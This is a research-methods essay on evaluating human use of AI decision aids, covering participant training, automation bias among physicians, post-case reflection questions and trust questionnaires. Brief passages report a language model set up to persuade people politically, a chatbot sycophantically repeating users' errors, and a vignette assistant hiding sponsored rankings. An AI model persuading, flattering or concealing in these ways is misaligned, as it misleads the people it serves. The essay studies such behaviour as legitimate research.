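Learning to use a tool includes learning to read its explanations. Lai, Liu and Tan asked 480 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Five groups of 80 first took a tutorial made up of guidelines, ten example reviews with the words the model relied on highlighted, or both. A sixth group had no training. Nobody had help from the model during the test. All five trained groups did better than the untrained group, getting about 60% right, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of them. The model alone was right 86% of the time. In a second experiment, all 480 participants were trained, and showing them coloured highlights during the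 test raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%.

Participants' opinions of the training were a poor guide to its effect. The combined tutorial was the most popular, and 90% of its users called it helpful, yet it did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = .10). The ten examples also happened to be reviews that the model had classified correctly, so nobody practised rejecting bad advice.

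Mozannar and colleagues taught participants where the aid fails. Their software searched earlier decisions for groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the aid too much or too little. A language model then described each group, for example as "clear highways at night". In each lesson, participants judged one case, learned whether they and the aid had been right, and then read the description with advice to use or ignore the aid on such cases. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

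With 50 people per condition, those who took the lessons spotted traffic lights with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for those who had seen only the card (p = .042). People given a simpler version, with practice and feedback on cases chosen by another method but no descriptions, reached 80.4%. This was not significantly better than the card alone, but it was close to the result of the full lessons, so the descriptions may have added little. On a second task, multiple-choice questions, the lessons did not improve accuracy (74.4% with them and 75.0% without). The researchers suggest that the aid's written explanations in that task already showed when it was unsure.

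Showing participants an aid's errors can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 crowd workers judged hotel reviews in two batches of ten, with an aid that was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, three of the four groups examined eight more reviews, corrected the aid's highlighted words and learned whether its advice had been right. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

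| Trained groups | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the aid's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the aid was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the aid was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The training made participants less willing to take the aid's advice, including good advice, but no better at resisting bad advice. They would have done better by copying the aid every time. One likely reason they became less willing is that the aid was wrong on four of the eight training reviews but only two of every ten study reviews. Participants had already underestimated the aid before the training, putting its accuracy at about six in ten. Acceptance of good advice fell most in the group that saw the aid's errors first (from 43% to 29%), but the differences between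 the three presentation orders were not statistically significant.

In a small study, researchers should teach participants to recognise a specific kind of failure, such as poor predictions for patients over 80, and tell them how often it occurs. If participants are warned only that "the AI can be wrong", they have to guess when it is likely to be wrong.

### AI-trained physicians and wrong advice

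Two recent trials in Pakistan tested physicians who had already received AI training. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, researchers randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to use either a language model plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes to diagnose up to six written cases. Those with the model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who could consult it.

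The other trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o on six cases. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

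Across six cases, physicians offered error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed recommendations on three of the cases averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

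The result shows that 20 hours of AI literacy training does not make physicians immune to bad advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to give both right and wrong advice to a trained group and an untrained group. A study with 16 experts would have only eight in each group, so it is better to train everyone the same way and describe the training.

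Shorter literacy courses have had mixed results, and studies of them do not always measure decisions. The role-playing course in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) led to higher scores on an AI-literacy questionnaire (55.2 against 51.4), but someone can score well on it and still accept a wrong diagnosis. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items for survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with a chatbot and then revise it. Everyone watched a video on AI literacy. Some then learned general prompting tips, while others learned to counter the chatbot's tendency to agree with them. In the second group, the chatbot became less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank, but it still carried over users' errors, and final rankings were no more accurate.

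### How training changes the result

Training can lead participants to trust or doubt an aid, sometimes on purpose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated aid. The aid was right on the first ten, to establish its credibility, and wrong on 12 of the other 40. When its suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. No group saw errors from the start, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the first ten correct suggestions. A demonstration that uses only the aid's best cases could have the same effect.

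Warning participants about an AI can instead reduce its influence on them. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model set up to change their political views. A brief warning that such models can persuade people and select the information they present cut the change in belief by about half. This is useful protection against persuasion, but a decision aid is usually right, so a similar warning could lead participants to reject good advice.

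In an invented example, doctors disagree with an aid on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the aid is right on 70 of them. Doctors who switch to its answer 60% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, accept 42 right answers and reject 12 wrong ones, which gives 54 correct decisions. If a warning halves their switching to 30%, they accept nine wrong answers instead of 18. Over-reliance falls by half, so the warning would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance. But the doctors also reject 49 right answers instead of 28, and their correct decisions fall to 42, made up of 21 right answers accepted and 21 wrong ones rejected.

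Training can also spoil the comparison with unaided work. The tutorials on hotel reviews improved people's decisions even without the aid, because the tutorials taught the task as well as the tool. Researchers should therefore give any guidance on the task to everyone before the first block, and teach the aid just before the aided block. Some of what people learn with the aid will still carry over into a later unaided block.

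Participants keep learning after the training session ends. If experts need three cases to get used to a screen and judge only five with it, they make most of their judgments while still learning to use it.

### Checking whether the training worked

A comprehension test should cover the facts that affect decisions. For the invented aid above, the researcher could ask what the prediction means, what information the aid lacks, and for which patients it is least accurate. Open questions are better than true-or-false ones. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), participants had to describe for themselves where the aid was strong or weak. Mozannar and colleagues report that only half did so correctly, and that this half also performed significantly better than the rest. This may be because more able participants were better at both describing the aid and doing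 the task.

Piloting the test is also worthwhile. In a 16-person pilot, Lai, Liu and Tan found that some participants thought an AI had written the fake reviews, which were in fact written by people. They added questions to catch this misunderstanding and disqualified anyone who failed them. A large online study can exclude people and still have enough participants. In a study of 12 specialists, excluding two who misunderstood the aid would remove a sixth of the sample, and those two may resemble many future users. The researcher should instead explain again, repeat the question and report how many people needed help.

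Researchers can check whether participants are still learning by plotting decision time, accuracy and agreement with the aid by case position. The order of cases has to vary between participants, or a hard third case will look like a drop in skill. With 16 experts, one answer changes the accuracy at a position by about six percentage points, so only a large trend will stand out. Decision times are often more informative. If the first case takes twice as long as later cases typically do, researchers can report the results with and without it, provided they planned to do so before seeing the data.

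Researchers should also publish the script, the card, the practice cases and the test. Readers can then see whether the training contained advice such as "check the albumin first", which would explain a finding that experts checked the albumin. A recorded demonstration gives every participant the same wording, and the researcher can still answer questions afterwards.

### How much training is fair

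Researchers disagree about whether to train participants until they are competent or only as much as real users would be trained. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* argues for teaching people when to rely on an aid before anyone deploys it. David Sontag, who worked on that research, suggests in Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* that doctors may first have to complete such training, and that the design of clinical trials may need rethinking. On this view, a study of untrained people mostly records mistakes that would disappear after a week of use.

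The opposing view is that a hospital's results will depend on the training it actually provides. In its guidance on human factors testing, which checks whether people can use a medical device safely, the FDA asks manufacturers to match participants' training to what real users would receive, which may be very little. *Implementation of AI in oncology*, a systematic review, found that most projects gave users minimal or no formal training, and one educational project offered trainee surgeons a one-minute video. Real users may also meet a difficult case weeks after their training, rather than ten minutes after it as study participants do.

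The second view is stronger when the claim concerns daily work. If a hospital plans to send staff a one-page leaflet, participants should get the same leaflet, and a good result after an hour of coaching would not support buying the aid. Training to competence suits a study of what the aid could achieve, as long as the report gives the cost of the training alongside the benefit. For an early prototype, researchers can combine the two approaches by letting each expert try one practice case with only the planned instructions, noting where the expert gets stuck, and then giving the full training before the test cases.

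## Asking for reasons after each case

The form in the AICare study did not ask clinicians to explain how they had reached their decisions. Researchers can ask about this after a case with an open or rated *reflection question*. If a doctor accepts a wrong prediction, her answer may show whether she overlooked the error or noticed it but trusted the aid over her own judgment. But people do not always know why they made a decision, and answering can change how they decide the next case.

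### Ways of asking

A confidence rating takes only a few seconds, but it gives no reasons.

A fixed question offers a list of possible influences. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) used one in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* with 30 data scientists, who checked a model's predictions of acute kidney injury for 12 hospital patients with COVID-19. For each patient, participants saw three screens, each adding charts that explained the prediction. After each screen they judged whether the prediction was right, and at the end they chose what had influenced them most. They chose the charts from the first screen in 17% of answers, the second in 28% and the third in 35%. In another 19%, they chose the comparison between the patient's charts and charts of the model as a whole.

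Baniecki and colleagues conclude that each further explanation had more impact. However, all participants saw the screens in the same order, so they may have favoured the charts they saw last. The third screen also added two charts, while the second added only one. The list named types of chart, so someone who had relied on the patient's creatinine level could say so only under "other".

An open "why" question lets people give reasons the researchers did not list. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who gave the AI lower trust ratings used the evidence behind its answers more. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This comment suggests that distrust may have led participants to check the evidence, an explanation the ratings alone could not provide.

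In *thinking aloud*, participants say what they are thinking as they work. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, analysed 13 transcripts of mushroom experts talking through slides about a model that separates edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The researchers had prepared a recording of someone thinking aloud as an example for participants. At times the experts talked about mushroom biology instead of interpreting the charts, some because they could not read a chart and others because they thought the data useless for identifying a species. In a separate questionnaire, the experts rated the explanations as fairly understandable, so the ratings alone would not have revealed either problem.

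The researchers also asked the experts what they learned from each chart about recognising edible mushrooms. The experts had to interpret the chart to answer, so the transcripts partly record explanations they produced for the interviewer rather than thoughts they would have had anyway.

In a replay interview, experts watch a recording of their own work on a case and say what they remember thinking. This does not disturb the original decision, but it relies on memory and lengthens the session, so Bobek and colleagues preferred to have people talk while they worked. A researcher can replay two or three cases in the last 15 minutes of a session. The researcher should choose them by a rule set in advance, such as the first case in which the expert accepted wrong advice, and should not reveal the right answer until the expert has finished, because people who know they were wrong may start to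 defend themselves.

### Four questions for one case

The questions below are for the invented intensive-care aid from the training script. The expert answers them after submitting a final decision on one patient.

| Question | Form of answer | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "How likely is it that your decision is right?" | 50% to 100% | Whether confidence is lower on the cases the expert gets wrong |
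| "What do you remember thinking while you decided?" | One to three sentences | Thoughts about this patient, including ones the researchers did not expect |
| "Which information influenced you most?" | Up to two of: vital signs, laboratory values, medical history, the aid's prediction, the aid's reasons, other | Whether the expert leans on the aid more for some patients than for others |
| "What did you make of the aid's prediction for this patient?" | One sentence | Whether the expert had doubts about a wrong prediction before accepting it |

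An end-of-session questionnaire cannot show what a doctor thought about each patient, because she gives one answer for all of them. A doctor who was sure about eight patients and guessed on two will probably report high confidence overall. After ten patients, she may also have forgotten what she thought about the third.

The open question comes before the list so that the list does not influence the answer. The last question would have helped in the vignette study by Choudhury and colleagues, which could not show whether participants had noticed the errors they accepted. Its wording is neutral because "Did you spot an error?" would prompt experts to look for errors in the next case. In the unaided block, researchers can drop the last question and remove the aid from the list.

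### When stated reasons are reliable

People can sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with their decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

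Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain a decision often pick a cause that sounds plausible rather than remembering how they decided. In one experiment, women judged a job applicant after reading a file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants' reports of how much each detail had affected them closely matched the actual effects when they judged her intelligence (a correlation of .94), but not when they rated how much they liked her (−.31). Other people, who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would influence them, did about as well on intelligence and as badly on liking, which suggests that the participants had been guessing too. But correlations across five details are very imprecise, and a later reanalysis of the data found evidence that participants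 did have some access to their own reasoning.

Professionals did somewhat better in earlier research that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each piece of information, and their answers partly matched the weights that researchers calculated from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson think this is because professionals can recite the rules they learned in training. A kidney specialist who writes "low albumin" may therefore be describing this decision or repeating textbook knowledge about dialysis patients.

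People may find an aid's influence as hard to notice as the effect of the stockings' position. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people explained the choices they had made after an AI agent tried to persuade them. Most of their reasons were practical or personal. Relatively few mentioned the agent, but this does not prove that it had little influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) therefore treats people's awareness of an AI's influence and the change in their decisions as separate outcomes.

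Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the inaccurate reports came from asking for the wrong things. They argue that people can report what they were paying attention to, especially while it is still in short-term memory. Many of the questions in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed came too late or asked for something participants had never thought about. For example, asking why a participant had taken more electric shock than average invites speculation rather than recall. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that the review was selective, and that participants may have been responding to what they thought the researchers expected.

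Ericsson and Simon's account suggests asking experts immediately after a specific case what they remember thinking about it. The question should also give away as little as possible. A doctor who says unprompted "I saw that her albumin had fallen" gives better evidence than one who names albumin when the researcher asks which values she checked. A "yes" to "Did you check the albumin?" is weaker still, because she could say it without remembering anything.

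Experts may have little to report even when the question is well worded. Ericsson and Simon point out that people carry out highly practised tasks without holding the intermediate steps in short-term memory. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may have nothing to report except the diagnosis. If an expert's account does not mention the aid or a laboratory value, researchers should not conclude that it did not affect the decision.

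The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results of their thinking. A statement like "I noticed the high potassium" is therefore fairly credible soon after the decision, but researchers need other evidence before they accept a causal claim like "The potassium made me choose intensive care."

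### How asking can change decisions

*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by the act of measuring it. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Questioning trust in AI research*, where 149 people judged patterns in abstract figures with advice from an AI. Participants filled in a shorter or longer trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of tasks. Neither the timing nor the length of the questionnaire affected how often they agreed with the AI or how long they took.

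This is reassuring for studies that use a trust scale between blocks, but a small effect is still possible. An experiment comparing two groups of about 75 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly half a standard deviation or more.

Asking for written reasons after every case is also a much stronger intervention than asking for a trust rating. People can rate their trust in an aid without looking at any case again, but to justify a decision they have to go back over the evidence. After two or three cases they expect to be asked, so they may look for something to write before they decide, and they may avoid decisions that would be awkward to defend to a researcher.

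Older experiments that Ericsson and Simon reviewed support this distinction. In one, 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as 20 who worked in silence, but took about 50% longer. In another, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did much better on a harder version. The experimenters suggested that having to give reasons forced people to think. Asking people to think aloud in the strict sense is therefore less likely to change their decisions than asking them for reasons, though it makes decision times hard to interpret.

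Extra thinking can also change how people use an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 crowd workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In three other versions, participants had to click to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds, but none had to write reasons.

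| | Ordinary versions | Versions that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it named the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% |

Participants over-relied on the AI less when the design encouraged them to think, though they found these designs more complex. Their accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so they probably did worse on the meals where the AI was right. Some over-reliance remained, since people without any AI did better on the meals where it would have misled them, finding the right ingredient in 49% of those meals.

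If a 30-second wait can have such an effect, a written justification might too. Experts who must justify every decision may resist bad advice better than they would in their ordinary work, so a study that asks for reasons after every case could underestimate over-reliance.

### Limiting the effect on decisions

The software should lock the expert's final decision before the questions appear. Otherwise, a doctor who struggles to justify her choice may change it to one that is easier to explain. This differs from the two-step workflow discussed in *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), because the expert has already seen the aid's advice. Locking the decision does not protect later cases, for which the expert may prepare an answer in advance.

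Experts are less likely to anticipate the questions if researchers ask about only some cases and don't announce which. This also saves time. If the questions take 90 seconds per case, asking after all ten cases adds 15 minutes to the session, while asking after four adds six. If the aid is wrong on three of the ten, a random choice of four will include only about one case with wrong advice. It is better to draw two at random from those three and two from the other seven. Sixteen experts would then provide 32 accounts of wrong advice and 32 of right advice.

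To measure reactivity, researchers need to compare decisions made under different rules. Comparing the decisions on these four cases with those on the other six won't reveal it, because the expert makes all ten without knowing whether questions will follow, so any anticipation affects them all. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 64 students had to justify each decision to accept or reject an AI writing suggestion, while 65 others only made the decisions. With 16 experts, researchers can instead tell everyone that questions will follow every case in one block and none in the other. Half of the experts would start with each block. Those who start with the questions may continue to prepare reasons afterwards, so researchers should also analyse the first blocks separately.

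Such a comparison can detect only a large effect. In an invented example, 16 experts judge five aided cases in each block. They agree with the aid in 56 of 80 decisions without the questions (70%) and 48 of 80 with them (60%). If all the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences compatible with the data) runs from a drop of about 25 percentage points to a rise of about five. So the questions may have greatly reduced agreement or not reduced it at all.

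Most small studies therefore have to limit reactivity without being able to measure it well. They should at least ask for reasons after the same number of aided and unaided cases, so that both conditions get the benefit of extra thought. This does not fully remove the problem, because extra thought can also help people resist bad advice, and only the aided cases include advice.

### Checking reasons against other evidence

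Researchers can compare some stated reasons with a log of what the expert opened on the screen. If a doctor writes that falling blood pressure decided the case, but the log shows that she never opened the blood pressure chart, she may have made up the reason afterwards without realising it, or she may have read the value somewhere else. If she did open the chart, it may have influenced her, but the log cannot prove that it did. Logs also help little with information that is always visible.

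Zhu and colleagues could have checked the features that clinicians ticked against the screen recordings. A clinician who ticked albumin without ever looking at its values on the risk curve may have done so only because it is a standard risk factor. This check would not work in the unaided block, because recordings of a static summary would not show which values a clinician had looked at.

Researchers can test a stated reason more strongly by changing it. For example, they can prepare two versions of a patient's record that differ only in blood pressure and show each version to half of the experts. If both groups say that blood pressure was decisive but make the same decisions, it probably mattered less than they think. With eight experts per version, this test can detect only large effects.

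As another check, Nisbett and Wilson suggest asking experts what usually matters in such decisions before showing them any cases. If the experts later give the same reasons for every patient, their answers may contain little beyond this general knowledge. A remark such as "the aid ignored yesterday's operation" is more informative, because nobody could have made it without looking at the patient's record.

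### Fatigue and shrinking answers

Experts may give shorter and less careful reasons as they work through a series of cases. In the kidney study, participants answered four questions about each of 12 patients, and the questionnaire took about 45 minutes. Only 31 of the 46 respondents completed it, and Baniecki and colleagues excluded one of these for answering "I don't know" at every step. The other 15 may not have stopped because of fatigue, but clinicians at the end of a shift are unlikely to have more patience for a long questionnaire.

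If the order of cases varies between experts, researchers can plot the length of each answer against the case's position in the sequence. If the average answer falls from 30 words to eight, the experts may be tired, or they may have settled into a routine and have less to report. Longer decision times or more missing ratings would point to fatigue. Either way, a theme that appears mainly in early answers may be just as important in later cases.

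Letting experts speak their answers can help. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which spoken and written responses differed in number and kind, and people censored themselves more when writing. Asking about fewer cases is better than pressing tired experts for detail. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win a game, but said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave an incorrect description.

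## Measuring trust with rating scales

Written reasons show what an expert thought of one case, but they are hard to compare across a group, so most researchers use rating scales for that. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. The most common questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general.

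### From twelve answers to one score

Respondents rate each of the 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Researchers reverse the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, so that a higher number always means more trust, then average all 12 to get a single score. The table shows the answers of an invented kidney specialist.

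| Item (shortened) | Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Deceptive | 2 | 6 |
| 2. Underhanded | 1 | 7 |
| 3. Suspicious of its intent or output | 3 | 5 |
| 4. Wary of it | 5 | 3 |
| 5. Will cause harm | 2 | 6 |
| 6. Confident in it | 5 | 5 |
| 7. Provides security | 4 | 4 |
| 8. Has integrity | 5 | 5 |
| 9. Dependable | 5 | 5 |
| 10. Reliable | 5 | 5 |
| 11. Can trust it | 5 | 5 |
| 12. Familiar with it | 3 | 3 |

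The right-hand column adds up to 59, so her score is 59 / 12 = 4.92. The average doesn't show that she is wary of the aid even though she finds it reliable.

In the AICare study, Zhu and colleagues cite the scale by Jian and colleagues but reverse-score items 1, 4, 6, 9 and 11 instead of items 1 to 5. This is correct for their questionnaire, because they changed the statements. Their item 11, for example, is "I distrust the system", where the original has "I can trust the system".

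Combining the original statements with AICare's list of reversed items would wrongly lower the specialist's score from 4.92 to 3.42, which looks like mild distrust. Someone who trusted the aid completely and someone who distrusted it completely would both score 4.0, because six items would count in the right direction and six in the wrong one. Researchers can catch such errors by entering a made-up respondent who answers 1 to every distrust item and 7 to every trust item, which should give a score of 7.

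### Do scores fall when the system gets worse?

A useful trust scale should give lower scores to a system that deserves less trust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested this in four online experiments with US adults, reported in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. In the first, 270 people read a short story about an AI system that had performed well or badly. In one story, a virtual assistant had recommended a phone plan with poor reception, and the user was stuck with it for six months. In the second experiment, with another 270 people, the stories varied the system's integrity. The less honest assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so.

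| System | What varied | Score for worse version | Score for better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Performance | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Virtual assistant | Performance | 3.38 | 5.03 |
| Medical diagnosis app | Performance | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| Self-driving car | Integrity | 3.03 | 4.78 |
| Virtual assistant | Integrity | 2.83 | 5.09 |
| Airline booking app | Integrity | 3.18 | 4.83 |

All six differences were statistically significant. McGrath and colleagues then used the answers to build a short version, the S-TIAS, from three of the 12 items (6, 10 and 11). These items cover confidence in the system, its reliability and whether the respondent can trust it. They correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with people's stated intention to use the system.

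In the third experiment, 182 people read about the good or the bad phone-plan assistant and answered either the long or the short scale. The bad assistant averaged 3.45 on the long scale and 2.66 on the short one, while the good assistant averaged 5.05 and 5.22. A fourth experiment, with 180 people, varied the assistant's integrity. The honest assistant scored higher on both scales, even though none of the short scale's three items mentions honesty. But in the third experiment the bad assistant scored 0.79 points lower on the short scale than on the long one, so researchers should not compare a short-scale score from one study with a long-scale score from another.

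Scharowski and colleagues used videos instead of stories. Each of their 1,485 participants, also in the US, watched one video of an automated vehicle and one of a chatbot, with one system working properly and the other failing. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers averaged the trust items and the distrust items separately, without reverse-scoring any.

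| System | Trust items | Distrust items |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, working | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot, failing | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Vehicle, working | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Vehicle, failing | 2.06 | 4.95 |

Even the chatbot that answered every question correctly averaged only 4.57 on the trust items, so the scale's midpoint of 4 is a poor benchmark for a score such as AICare's 5.18.

These experiments are good evidence that the scales detect large differences, but the failures they used were blatant. A fall in a decision aid's accuracy from 90% to 80% is much harder to notice, and the experiments do not show whether it would lower trust scores. The participants were also members of the public who read about a system or watched it, rather than professionals who worked with it. McGrath and colleagues found that trust scores strongly predicted people's intention to follow the system's advice, but they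 did not observe any decisions. Statements such as "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" are also so similar that one would expect the answers to agree.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of one dimension because ratings of the two correlated at about −.95 in their research. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker relationship. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, gives a correlation of −.67 after two items were removed.

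The researchers used *confirmatory factor analysis*, which tests how well an assumed grouping of items explains the correlations between people's answers. They compared treating all 12 items as one group with splitting them into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust.

| Measure of fit | Recommended value | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error of approximation | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
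| Standardized root mean square residual | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| Comparative fit index | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The two-group model met two of the three criteria and the one-group model met none. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise against a total score and recommend separate averages for trust (items 6 to 12) and distrust (items 1 to 5, not reversed). The invented specialist would score 4.57 for trust and 2.60 for distrust.

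Separate scores for trust and distrust can distinguish people who have the same total. Suppose one doctor averages 3.0 for trust and 1.0 for distrust, while another averages 5.0 and 3.8. Both have a total of 4.67. The first may not know the aid well enough to have an opinion, and so need more experience with it. The second may have seen it do well on some patients and badly on others, and could tell the developers where it fails.

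Correlations with people's emotions also suggest that distrust is more than a lack of trust. In the 2024 version, positive feelings correlated .40 with trust but only −.14 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, these correlations should be about equally strong.

However, the five distrust items are the five negatively worded ones. People tend to answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the topic, and this alone can split a questionnaire's items into two groups. Both research teams acknowledge the problem. McGrath and colleagues found the same two groups but still consider the total score a suitable measure of trust, because answers to all 12 items are closely related. This argument is weak, since two moderately correlated groups of items can also produce closely related answers overall. A better test would include positively worded distrust items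 and negatively worded trust items, such as "The system is not reliable".

A small study cannot settle whether trust and distrust should be reported as one score or two. Scharowski and colleagues wanted at least 700 responses per video for their analysis. For a study of 12 experts, reporting two scores is safer because readers who prefer a combined score can calculate it from them. Separate scores also make it easier to spot respondents who tick the same option for every item. Someone who answers 6 throughout gets an unremarkable combined score of 4.33, but scores of 6 for both trust and distrust are a clear warning.

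The 2024 version also recommended dropping item 4 ("wary") and item 12 ("familiar"). Even without them, the two-group model fitted well for only one of the four videos. The 2025 version keeps all 12 items. Researchers can include all 12 and check whether their conclusions change without these two. Leaving them out would raise the invented specialist's trust score to 4.83 and lower the distrust score to 2.00.

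### Choosing a scale

Madsen and Gregor's 2000 scale has 25 items in five groups, one of which covers personal attachment to the system, which an expert is unlikely to form in an hour. Körber's 2019 questionnaire has 19 items, including some on the developers' intentions and the respondent's general tendency to trust automation. In 2023, Hoffman and colleagues compiled eight items from older scales, including the one by Jian and colleagues.

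| Scale | Items | Origin | Evidence from the two validation projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Words people associate with trust in machines | Scores differ between good and bad AI systems; two groups of items fit better than one |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | Research on trust in computer systems | Not tested |
| Körber | 19 | Theories of trust in automation | Not tested |
| Hoffman and colleagues | 8 | Older trust scales | Scores differ between good and bad AI systems; one group of items fits well |
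| S-TIAS | 3 | Three items from Jian and colleagues | Scores differ between good and bad versions of one virtual assistant |
| Single question | 1 | Often written for one study | Not tested |

The eight-item scale by Hoffman and colleagues is a good choice for researchers who want a single trust score. On its five-point response scale, the working chatbot averaged 3.55 and the failing one averaged 1.73. The scale has only one negative statement, so it cannot measure distrust separately. Its scores correlated at .93 with those from the trust items by Jian and colleagues, so using both would add little.

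A short scale is better for tracking trust over time. Answering 12 items after each of ten cases would mean 120 ratings per expert, compared with 30 for the three-item S-TIAS. In a study like AICare's, experts could answer the three items after the training and again after the aided block, which would show whether using the aid had changed their trust. They could answer the other nine items at the end of the session to complete the long scale.

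Single questions are even quicker and very common. McGrath and colleagues cite a review that counted 30 trust scales and found that researchers most often wrote their own measures, many with only one item. A single question may be the only practical option when experts rate their trust after every case. But if an expert misreads it, the whole score is wrong, and researchers have no other answers to check it against.

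### The cost of changing the wording

Vereschak and colleagues, cited by Scharowski and colleagues, estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of the trust questionnaire they use. Many changes are small. Scharowski and colleagues, for example, replaced "the system" with "the AI". But even one word may matter. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 hospital clinicians for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, and eight preferred a version of an alert that did not mention AI. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, so the mention of AI was not necessarily the reason.

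Zhu and colleagues changed the scale much more. Only six of their 12 statements resemble ones in the original, and they replaced the response labels "not at all" and "extremely" with levels of agreement. In their script, they told clinicians that validated scales make findings "comparable to established benchmarks", but evidence about the original scale does not automatically apply to a version in which half the statements are new.

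The new statements also changed what the score measures. Clinicians rated both "I am familiar with how the system works" and "I am unfamiliar with how the system works", so familiarity makes up a sixth of the AICare score. A doctor who gave the most trusting answer to the other ten items but was completely unfamiliar with how the system worked would score 6.0 instead of 7.0. In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, familiarity was the item least related to the rest of the scale.

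Some of the original items fit decision aids badly. A doctor may think "The system provides security" refers to data protection. Researchers can keep such an item for comparison with other studies and add a clearer one that they report separately. If they have to replace items, they should publish the exact wording and avoid comparing the score with published averages.

### Naming the situation

Even a well-worded item is ambiguous if it does not say what the AI is supposed to do. Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

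| Patient | Would somewhat or strongly trust AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| In the emergency department, no clear diagnosis yet | 25 of 57 (44%) |

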